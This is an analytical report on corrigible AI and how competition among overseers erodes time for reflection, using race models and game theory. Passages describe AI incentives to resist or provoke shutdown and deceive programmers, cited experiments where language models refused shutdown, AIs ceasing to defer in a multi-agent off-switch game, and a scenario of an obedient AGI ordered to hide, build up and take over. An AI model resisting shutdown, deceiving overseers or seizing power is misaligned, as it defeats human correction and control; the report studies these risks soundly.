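# Competition among overseers of corrigible AI and the loss of time to reflect

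## What corrigible AI promises, and what competition can take away

Corrigible AI helps its overseer stay informed about its behaviour, stay in control of it, and correct it or shut it down. The overseer is the person, company or state whose instructions and corrections the AI follows; some authors say "principal" or "operator" instead. Researchers took up the idea because programmers rarely get a system's goals right on the first try, and a capable AI with slightly wrong goals could have reason to resist attempts to correct it.

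Most work on corrigibility considers one AI and one overseer, but several competing companies and states are building powerful AI. Even if every system obeys its overseer, the overseers may still race each other, bargain badly or manipulate one another, and so make irreversible choices before they have worked out what they want.

### Two meanings of "corrigible"

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) begins with the argument that an agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it by continuing to maximise it, so the agent has a reason to stop anybody from changing its goal. It still has that reason if it learns that its programmers had intended a different goal, and learning this may even give it a motive to deceive them.

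A corrigible agent does not follow this pattern. Soares and colleagues set four conditions for corrigibility. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they are broken. Finally, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must also be corrigible.

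Soares and colleagues found these conditions hard to meet even in a toy case. An agent acts, its programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary goal if the programmers don't press the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. Soares and colleagues proved that, if the agent can influence the programmers at some sacrifice, it gains by preventing the press when the reward is too low. When the reward is too high, it gains by causing the press, perhaps by doing harm on purpose to alarm the programmers. Setting the reward equal to what the agent could get by continuing to run removes both incentives in the toy case, but the researchers knew of no design that met all their requirements.

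The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a good deal more from corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), an informal essay with the same title, he lists what he would like AI systems to help him do:

- find out whether he built the right AI, and correct his mistakes if he did not;
- stay informed about how the AI behaves, and avoid unpleasant surprises;
- make better decisions and get clearer about his own preferences;
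- acquire resources and keep effective control of them;
- make sure that his AI systems go on doing all of this.

Christiano's proposed AI acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it stop when told to, rather than relying on finely balanced rewards. He also argues that small errors tend to correct themselves. An AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it helps to improve it and builds successors that do the same. He grants that an AI that has to learn corrigibility from examples could learn it unreliably.

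Both meanings are still in use. Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 requirements, beginning with willingness to shut down when a button is pressed. Max Harms, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, takes a view closer to Christiano's. He would train AI to have deference to human control as its only goal, because a further goal, such as making the world good, gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown.

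The meanings can have different implications when an overseer's present orders conflict with what the overseer would conclude after longer thought. Suppose an AI judges that its overseer would, on reflection, want it to keep running. The 2015 conditions still require it to stop when someone presses the shutdown button. Christiano's broad meaning is less clear here, because "effective control" could refer to the overseer's present judgment or to the one they would reach on reflection.

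The broad meaning of corrigibility is the better one to assume in a study of competition, because it assumes more help from the AI. If harm persists even when every overseer has an AI that does everything on Christiano's list, then better corrigibility will not remove it. The list includes helping overseers clarify their preferences and acquire resources. When there are many overseers, one may gain resources at another's expense, and help with acquiring them can leave everyone less time to clarify their preferences.

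### Intent alignment, reflection and lock-in

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines a related property, intent alignment. An AI is aligned with an operator in this sense when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an AI goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned AI may also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

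Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what that is. An aligned AI would also work on the second problem, and like a person it might fail. He also admits that "what the operator wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". An undecided overseer may have no settled wish for the AI to serve.

Reflection, which Christiano calls deliberation, is working out what one wants and believes, alone or with others. It includes learning about the world, arguing, and settling disagreements. Competition is action to gain resources, power or influence relative to others, whether by trade, politics, persuasion or force. The two overlap in practice because people need to talk to one another to reflect, and they also use talk to get their way.

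An irreversible choice is one that its maker cannot undo without unacceptable losses if they change their mind. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change certain values, rulers or commitments. A company that builds a factory with only one possible use has made an irreversible choice but locked in very little. Lock-in would result if a group of states divided up the resources of space under a treaty that no later generation could amend.

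### The worry as a chain

With these terms the worry becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Each overseer has an AI that does what it is told, reports honestly and accepts correction.
2. Each overseer faces a choice that it could not undo, and does not yet know whether it would endorse that choice on reflection.
3. Reflection takes time. A rival may use the time to act first, at a cost to whoever waited.
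4. Each overseer, given what it expects of the others, therefore does better by acting before it has finished reflecting.
5. Each AI carries out its order, and the overseers are left with a choice that they would have rejected had they all waited and thought.

No step requires an AI to disobey or an overseer to be foolish. Treating a company or a state as a single chooser, as the argument does, is a simplification, because a state reflects largely through its citizens disagreeing with each other. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which holds in some circumstances and fails in others.

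An overseer also cannot easily leave the chain by using less AI. Christiano told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people may have no nice way to stop delegating to AI if no other way of getting things done is comparably efficient, and that this "might be a very hard coordination problem". He was talking about AI systems that do not do what people want, but his reasoning also applies to obedient ones, because an overseer that gives up an efficient AI falls behind in either case.

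### What waiting is worth: an illustration

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate step 4. An overseer can take an irreversible action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +100 to the overseer and a 0.4 probability of being worth −100. Reflection would reveal which of the two it is. Not acting is worth 0.

Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. An overseer that waits will act only if the answer is favourable, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Waiting is worth 40 more because it avoids the 40% chance of losing 100.

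Economists call this difference quasi-option value. The OECD, writing on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment, and traces the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. It depends on irreversibility. If the overseer could undo the act immediately and without loss on learning that it was a mistake, acting now would also be worth 60, and the overseer would gain nothing by waiting.

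Now let a rival act first with probability q during the wait, and let this leave the overseer that waited with −50.

| | Act would prove good (0.6) | Act would prove bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, and no rival moves | +100 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait, and a rival moves first | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Waiting is now worth 60 × (1 − q) − 50 × q, or 60 − 110q. Acting immediately is better once q exceeds 40/110, about 0.36. At q = 0.5, for instance, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 20, so the overseer acts even though it knows it has a 40 per cent chance of regretting it.

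Because q grows with the length of the wait, a rival in effect sets a deadline for reflection. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of moving in each month, q passes 0.36 in the ninth month, so an overseer that needs a year to think should not start. Extra rivals also raise q. One rival with a 10 per cent chance of moving first is no reason to hurry, but with five such rivals, acting independently, the chance that at least one moves is 41 per cent, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

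The AI's obedience doesn't change these numbers. A corrigible AI can correctly tell its overseer that waiting would be worth 60 if the rival also waited. The overseer can agree and still order the AI to act, and the AI will obey.

AI's *ability* could change the numbers by changing how long things take. Suppose good advice cuts nine months of reflection to three. The chance that the rival moves first, q, falls from about 0.37 to 0.14, and waiting is again the better choice. But the rival also has an AI, and if that AI makes the rival three times as likely to move in any given month, q over three months is about 0.39 and waiting loses its advantage. On this reckoning, whether AI leaves people more or less room to think depends on whether it speeds up reflection more than it speeds up rivals.

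An overseer might also hope to lower q by promising to hold off if the rival does the same, but corrigibility is something of an obstacle to this. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 essay observed that if an overseer can override any commitment its AI makes, other AI systems can trust that AI no further than they trust its overseer. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that an AI built to enforce a treaty could not be corrigible by either party to it, and suggested treating binding agreements as a separate problem from delegation to AI. That separation seems right, but q will not fall this way until somebody solves the problem of binding agreements.

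The illustration is most sensitive to the loss from coming second. If that loss is c, acting now is better than waiting once q exceeds 40/(60 + c). With c at 200, the threshold falls to 0.15, so acting now is better even against a fairly trustworthy rival. With c at 0, it rises to 0.67. If coming second brings a gain of more than 20, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

Economic models of investment show that rivalry does not always produce haste. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that may invest in competing research projects with uncertain returns, and found two types of equilibrium (an outcome from which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone). In one type, competition reduces the value of keeping the option open, and one firm invests earlier than its rival. In the other, both firms wait longer than a single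 firm would. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, modelled markets in which the follower benefits from what the first entrant does. Each firm then hopes that the other will go first, and both enter too late. These models describe firms and provide little direct evidence about states with powerful AI. Still, they suggest that the worry about losing time to reflect applies when coming second hurts, for example when whoever moves first gains a lasting military or economic lead.

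### How this differs from the fear of disobedient AI

Soares and colleagues studied corrigibility because they feared that an AI with goals its overseer did not intend would prevent the overseer from correcting it. This problem can arise with only one AI and one overseer. A design that never gave an AI any incentive to resist correction would solve it completely. But that design would not prevent the chain described above, because there the overseer gives the harmful order.

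The two problems share some arithmetic. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that knows its estimate of what its human wants may be wrong. It can take a proposed act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human judges well, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human will block the act when it is harmful. With the earlier numbers, the AI expects 20 from acting, 0 from switching itself off and 60 from waiting. An AI's deference to its overseer and an overseer's patience with its own reflection can therefore both rest on the expectation that somebody will soon know better, and a rival can undermine either one.

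*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines what happens when rivalry undermines an AI's deference. In one example, two nations each run an AI that watches for cyber threats, and each AI must choose between acting at once, waiting for human approval and switching itself off. If both wait, each side gets a payoff of 6 through coordinated diplomacy. If both act, they get in each other's way and receive 3 each. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Either AI would wait if the other were switched off, since waiting would then yield 5 and acting 4. When both are running, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both act. An AI does better by acting if it believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

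Agrawal and colleagues offer the example as an aid to intuition, so the payoffs are not estimates. It describes a breakdown of corrigibility, in which AI systems that would defer to their humans in isolation stop deferring when they interact with each other. The worry about overseers remains even if engineers prevent that breakdown. If the two governments replace the AI systems as players and choose between acting now and waiting to think, with the same payoffs, the game still has both equilibria.

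The worry rests on assumptions, including the generous one that alignment works. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language models refused to shut down in order to complete their goal, despite explicit instructions to the contrary. The purpose of the assumption is to identify what trouble would remain if alignment research succeeded. Someone who expects alignment to fail will think the question premature, and may well be right about which problem should come first, but this is no objection to the argument itself.

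It also assumes several overseers. A sole overseer with no possible rival has q = 0 and can think for as long as it likes. That is not obviously better, because an overseer usually gets rid of its rivals by defeating them, and the losers may never get to act on the results of their own reflection.

Finally, the argument assumes that some of the available choices are irreversible. If overseers can repair their mistakes fairly easily, a race wastes resources but does little lasting damage. The argument leaves open the empirical question of how many irreversible choices advanced AI will make possible, and how soon.

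Any remedy has to change one of the quantities in the illustration. Agreements that rivals can rely on would lower q. Guarantees for whoever comes second would reduce what an overseer loses by waiting. Christiano proposes letting AI systems compete while people reflect, so that an overseer could take its time deciding what it wants without falling behind.

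## How a race makes each overseer act sooner

The earlier illustration treated q, the chance that a rival moves first, as a fixed number. In a race, the rival chooses its own pace, and it hurries more if it expects the other side to hurry. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this pressure. Most concern technical safety, so applying them to reflection takes some care.

### A model in which caution costs speed

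*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

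Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its AI would then succeed with probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of coming second. So the runner-up stays behind as long as

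s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It therefore settles at s = D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The leader wins in every row. It gives up safety only because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it. Halving the lead would halve the leader's safety again.

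To see what more teams and more information do, let capabilities vary evenly between 0 and some maximum μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
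| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. The exception arises when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field. Information usually raises the risk too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes chances that it would not take in ignorance. (When enmity and μ are both low, though, the risk can be lower if everybody's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.)

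In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors by different reasoning. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most kinds of work. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

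The assumption that caution slows development seems reasonable for companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. That fits the model, in which any threat to the leader comes from a runner-up willing to be less careful. But people playing an idealised game have far less at stake than a government.

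### From safety to reflection

This report applies the model to reflection, which Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss. Suppose that every overseer has a corrigible AI, so technical accidents are not a concern. Let s be both the share of the necessary reflection that an overseer completes before making an irreversible choice and the chance that it will endorse the choice afterwards. Let D be the overseer's head start, and e how much it minds the rival getting its way. An overseer with a head start of 0.2 over a bitter enemy would then act after a fifth of the reflection it needed.

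The model fits reflection badly in a few places. Most importantly, it assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally, whereas an overseer that acts on half-formed wishes may mainly hurt itself. If its haste doesn't harm the rival, the runner-up gets 1 − e from staying behind, however little the leader has reflected. The leader can then raise s to D + 1 − e. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, that is 0.7 instead of 0.4. At e = 1, both formulas give 0.2. Moderately hostile overseers would therefore have more time to reflect than the original formula suggests, but bitter enemies would not.

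Enmity is also fixed in the model, but real overseers might find on reflection that they disagree less, or more, than they had supposed. Reflection doesn't always slow development, because a country's engineers can build while its citizens argue. There is a trade-off between reflecting and winning only when winning requires making the irreversible choice early. The race may also have no finishing line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. The formula D/e is therefore best used to show only that a narrower lead and greater enmity each leave less time to think, not to calculate how much time is left.

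### Obedient AI in many hands

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from building AI carelessly. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in 2024 that a comparable danger could arise after builders succeed in making AI obedient.

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders, partly because this looks easier than giving an AI good values and partly because the people in charge like power. He doubts that whoever has the first AGI will use it for a "pivotal act", which would stop everyone else from building their own. If AI improves fairly slowly, this would require ordinary means, such as sabotaging rival projects through their software and then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to make it. So AGIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more overseers.

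Eventually one overseer orders its AGI to hide, build up its own factories and intelligence, and take over. Each overseer knows that any of the others could do this, and that whoever does it first probably wins. Herd compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking no matter what the others do, even though all of them would prefer general peace to general war.

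One of several objections to the argument was that its premises conflict. If the first attack wins, then the first overseer could have used the same advantage to stop proliferation, so the pivotal act was feasible. If an attacker can't prevent others from building AI, then attacking first doesn't win. Herd's defenders answered that a feasible act can still be difficult and bloody, and that leaders might put it off until it was even bloodier. The premises are also compatible if the means of attack improve over time, so that the first AGI cannot dominate its rivals but a later one can. Even if the objection is right, it does little to address the concern about reflection, because an overseer that stops all the others as soon as it can makes an irreversible choice for everyone in a hurry.

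Another objection, from one critic, was that attackers have their clearest advantage in biotechnology, and that there is no reason to expect the same elsewhere. Herd thinks attackers generally have the advantage because it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to prevent one. He mentions drone strikes on data centres and on the people who control them, and forged messages that provoke nuclear launches. These examples show that an attacker could do great damage, but not that it could disarm every rival at once, and a surviving rival could hit back. Much would depend on whether defenders could detect a secret build-up in time, which nobody can yet know.

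This dispute matters even if nobody wants to attack. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reviews earlier arms races and notes that countries trying to protect themselves often threaten others by accident, especially when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software could help its overseer repair its own systems or break into a rival's.

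Herd raised the nuclear comparison, stressing how few states have nuclear weapons. There are nine, and deterrence has so far held among them. A critic replied that more states could mean more deterrence, because everyone else has reason to unite against an aggressor. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, uses invented payoffs to show why deterrence can work. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. If one side strikes first, it gets −2 because the other retaliates, and the other gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Each side therefore prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other.

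Those payoffs depend on the victim being able to retaliate. The essay quotes a commentator, Hunter Ash, who argues that the comparison with AI fails here because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superhuman AI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash has a point about AI that starts pursuing goals as soon as it exists, but corrigible AI, like a weapon, can sit unused until somebody gives the order. A secret build-up might still leave the victim with nothing to retaliate with. Leaders also made some nuclear decisions in a great hurry, so the absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that they had time to think.

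Finally, some readers objected that every overseer would have superhuman advice, so the AI systems would tell their overseers if racing was plainly going to end in disaster and cooperation was available. This would prevent wars that begin in miscalculation. But if attacking is the best reply to whatever the others do, honest AI systems would advise their overseers to attack. Advice is more useful when each overseer would prefer restraint if it could rely on the others to show restraint too. Even then, an overseer needs some reason to believe that its rivals received the same advice and will follow it.

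After the discussion, Herd thought a handful of governments with such AI could survive for a while, but not indefinitely. He hoped the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger and agree to halt further development.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether restraint can last without enforcement depends on what an overseer would do if it were sure its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway, but in a stag hunt it would hold back too. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, though each can catch a rabbit alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to desert goes for the rabbit.

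The following invented payoffs show the difference. They are the payoffs to one overseer, and the rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 4 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 9 | 4 |

Askell and colleagues give a general rule for cooperation, under which it is rational for an overseer to hold back when its expected payoff from doing so is higher than from racing. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, this means 10p > 9p + 4(1 − p) in the stag hunt above, so p must exceed 0.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough.

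Askell and colleagues derive from the rule five factors that favour cooperation: trust in the other side, large gains from mutual restraint, small losses if the other side cheats, small gains from cheating, and large losses if everyone races. Each can make up for a lack of the others. If holding back against a racing rival were worth 3 instead of 0, the overseer in the stag hunt would need only 50 per cent confidence. Any change in payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

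Askell and colleagues' rule about companies and safe products applies equally to overseers deciding whether to stop and think. It also helps with Herd's scenario, which is a prisoner's dilemma if overseers want to rule the world and will attack even peaceful rivals, but a stag hunt if they would rather be left alone and will attack only out of fear.

Extra rivals make cooperation in a stag hunt harder, in the same way that they raised q in the earlier illustration. Suppose an overseer will hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that no rival will race. If it is 97 per cent confident that each rival will hold back, independently of the others, it can hold back with seven rivals but not with eight.

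Herd's assumption that the players meet only once is also open to question. Players who deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating, and Askell and colleagues note that this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. They add that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single encounter. Abraham and colleagues modelled repeated play in which AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation was easier to sustain when AGI was unlikely to arrive in any one round and restraint brought large benefits in the meantime. An agreement that works for years could therefore weaken as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon.

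### What decides which game it is

Abraham and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, model a race between two countries that each choose baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x of being first, where x is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

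A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if c is larger. For example, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss c is 10 and a stag hunt if it is 20.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a comparable result in terms of the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once that chance exceeds 10 per cent. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about states. It models each state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that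 pauses alone always loses security, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is largely about whether governments would weigh a future catastrophe against falling behind now.

Even a very large shared harm does not make racing irrational if the rival is already racing. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a country facing an accelerating rival suffers the shared harm c whatever it does, so accelerating too is always better. Tan (2025) builds a model around this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Both sides bear the catastrophe equally, so it cancels out when each decides whether to deploy before the other. Making the catastrophe larger therefore restrains neither side and only widens the range of conditions in which both deploy at an expected loss. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing, because that model describes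 a choice made before a race begins, while his players are already in one. His result also relies on the extreme assumption that the second mover gets almost nothing. But if he is right about races under way, overseers who want time to reflect need to secure it early.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), assumes that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be and how far apart two states are. When the states are nearly level and fear the catastrophe less than losing, both race. When they fear it enough, both pause, either unconditionally or provided that each trusts the other. In some cases with a clear gap, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A leader's willingness to wait may therefore lead the laggard to hurry.

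*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among simple strategies. If the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with the threshold. In between, both outcomes are possible. In one intermediate example, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races and 0.3448 if it races too, so it keeps racing even though both firms would do better by slowing down together.

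Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so each needs to see whether the other is keeping to a slower pace. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Openness is therefore more likely to help overseers who would slow down if others did.

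In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, and in the online essay, fear of a shared disaster makes restraint attractive. Reliably corrigible AI would remove much of that fear, and so could turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is no argument for dangerous AI, since a race without accidents may well be better than a nervous truce with them. Some shared dangers would also remain. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of war between great powers, damage to liberal democracy, and loss of control of AI. War would be a shared loss even if every AI obeyed. But rivals have much less reason to hold back when a premature choice mainly harms whoever makes it.

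## What happens to those who pause

In the models so far, overseers hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry. An overseer could ignore this pressure and take all the time it needs, but rivals who carry on may gain so much power in the meantime that the patient overseer's conclusions hardly matter. This is selection in roughly the biological sense, because influence passes to those who were impatient to begin with, without anyone having to change their mind.

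Suppose that ten overseers have equally capable AI, and nine of them pause development to think. The tenth doubles its AI's capability every four months. Its share of the total capability rises from 10 per cent to 47 per cent after a year and 88 per cent after two. Persuading overseers to be patient can weaken the incentive to race, but selection still favours those who refuse to pause, even if there is only one.

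### A year's pause between two equals

Suppose two rivals each have a capability of 1 that doubles every four months. These numbers are again invented, though the doubling time is close to some recent measurements of AI progress. If one rival pauses for a year, the other doubles three times and reaches 8, so the pauser holds 1/(1 + 8), or one ninth, of the total. If the pauser then resumes at its old pace, both grow at the same rate and its share stays at one ninth.

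A party that pauses for T months ends up with a share of 1/(1 + 2^(T/4)), which is 46 per cent for a one-month pause and 26 per cent for a six-month pause.

Several things could make the gap smaller:

| What happens | Rival | Pauser | Pauser's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| The pauser copies all methods that are at least four months old | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| A cap lets the rival double only once in the year | 2 | 1 | 33% |
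| The rival hands over a quarter of its capability as a tax | 6 | 3 | 33% |

I chose the numbers so that each remedy leaves the pauser with a third, but the remedies differ in other ways. Methods can spread without an agreement, since researchers change jobs, publish papers and study each other's products. The cap also slows AI, which gives the rival more time to think. The tax requires someone strong enough to collect it from a party that holds eight ninths of everything, so the two sides would do well to agree on it before the pause.

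The illustration treats a share of capability as a share of influence, which may understate or overstate the pauser's influence. A small country can keep its independence beside a much larger one if laws, allies or weapons protect it. But a rival with eight times the capability might win a war, and then the pauser's one ninth of the total would give it no influence. The illustration also assumes that growth continues. If both sides eventually reach the same technological ceiling, the pauser catches up, unless its rival has used the lead to stop it.

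### Spending on other things

An overseer can also lose influence without pausing, by spending its resources on something else. Christiano imagines an unaligned AI that holds 1 per cent of the world's resources while humans hold the rest. If the AI spends everything on influencing the long-run future and the humans spend only a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10 per cent of the influence. A ruthless overseer with an obedient AI would have the same advantage over people who spend their money on their children or on a pleasant life.

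Christiano doesn't think this is a large problem. People who care less about the distant future have less say in it, but he regards this as a one-time loss rather than a disadvantage that keeps growing. A majority might also recover the loss, for instance by taxing savers. It doesn't always have to outcompete a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something harmful.

Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Christiano for years, found the first part of this reply too glib. He argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, in which case even a one-time loss would have deprived them of much of what they turned out to value. His objection is a particular problem for overseers who have not finished reflecting, since they don't yet know how much of their present spending they will regret.

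Taxing savers also works only while the majority is still stronger. In the example with ten overseers, the impatient one becomes more capable than the other nine combined after about 12.7 months. The other nine therefore have a little over a year to act together, and deciding whether they need to may take much of that time.

### When the pressure doesn't depend on who is in charge

The AI researcher Andrew Critch examined a more general form of this problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It doesn't much matter who walks in front. Somebody who wanted to keep one friend away might find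 it easier to redirect the whole group.

His main example is a "production web" of automated companies. In one version, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. Either way, companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so machines end up running nearly all companies. In a further version, governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Every version ends with the companies using up resources that people need to survive.

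Critch calls competitive pressure a control loop because it keeps removing whatever is slow. He counts the "race to the bottom" on AI safety as another case, since any company that keeps its standards falls behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argues, commenting as tkgilbert, that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than individual firms' choices do. He would ask, for example, whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators.

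If an overseer leaves the race to reflect, others can take its place. When a company pauses, its customers, investors and engineers can move to one that hasn't. Replacing its chief executive with somebody more thoughtful will not help much if this soon puts the company at a disadvantage in the market. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer. He adds that some competitive processes are good, such as competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

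Critics, including Christiano, replied that the AI systems in these stories had clearly stopped serving their owners. A company with aligned AI could automate everything, trade as fast as its competitors and still ask its shareholders what to do with the proceeds. The critics argued that competition would explain the company's high output but not why people got nothing from it.

Critch answered by describing a board that holds regular meetings with its automated chief executive to make sure it understands what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without meeting. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement.

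That AI is behaving corrigibly, because it informs its overseers, warns them and then obeys. The example shows how overseers can keep the right to change their minds while giving up the occasions when they would have changed them. It doesn't quite lead to human extinction, because the board could presumably call a meeting if the air were running out.

Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much a company or country loses by serving human values as it competes. Christiano thinks the loss of efficiency is very small, even over cosmic timescales. He expects harm mainly from insecure property rights, a race for space, or wars between blocs that save at different rates. Critch accepts that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but fears that those who seek only power could win quickly at the start. Secure property rights would reduce this danger if people established them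 early enough.

### When patience is nearly free

Christiano has estimated that society would lose about a billionth of the value at stake for each year it delays settling space. At that rate, a century of reflection would lose about one ten-millionth. The loss is small because travel between the stars takes millennia and astronomical change is slower still, so a late start barely reduces what people could eventually reach.

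The pauser in the illustration, by contrast, loses 39 percentage points of the total in a year. That is one side's loss from waiting alone, whereas Christiano estimates what everyone would lose by waiting together. A side that waited alone could also lose a lot in space, if nearby stars belonged to whoever reached them first. Christiano thinks people will probably abandon that rule before they set out, and expects strong global coordination by then.

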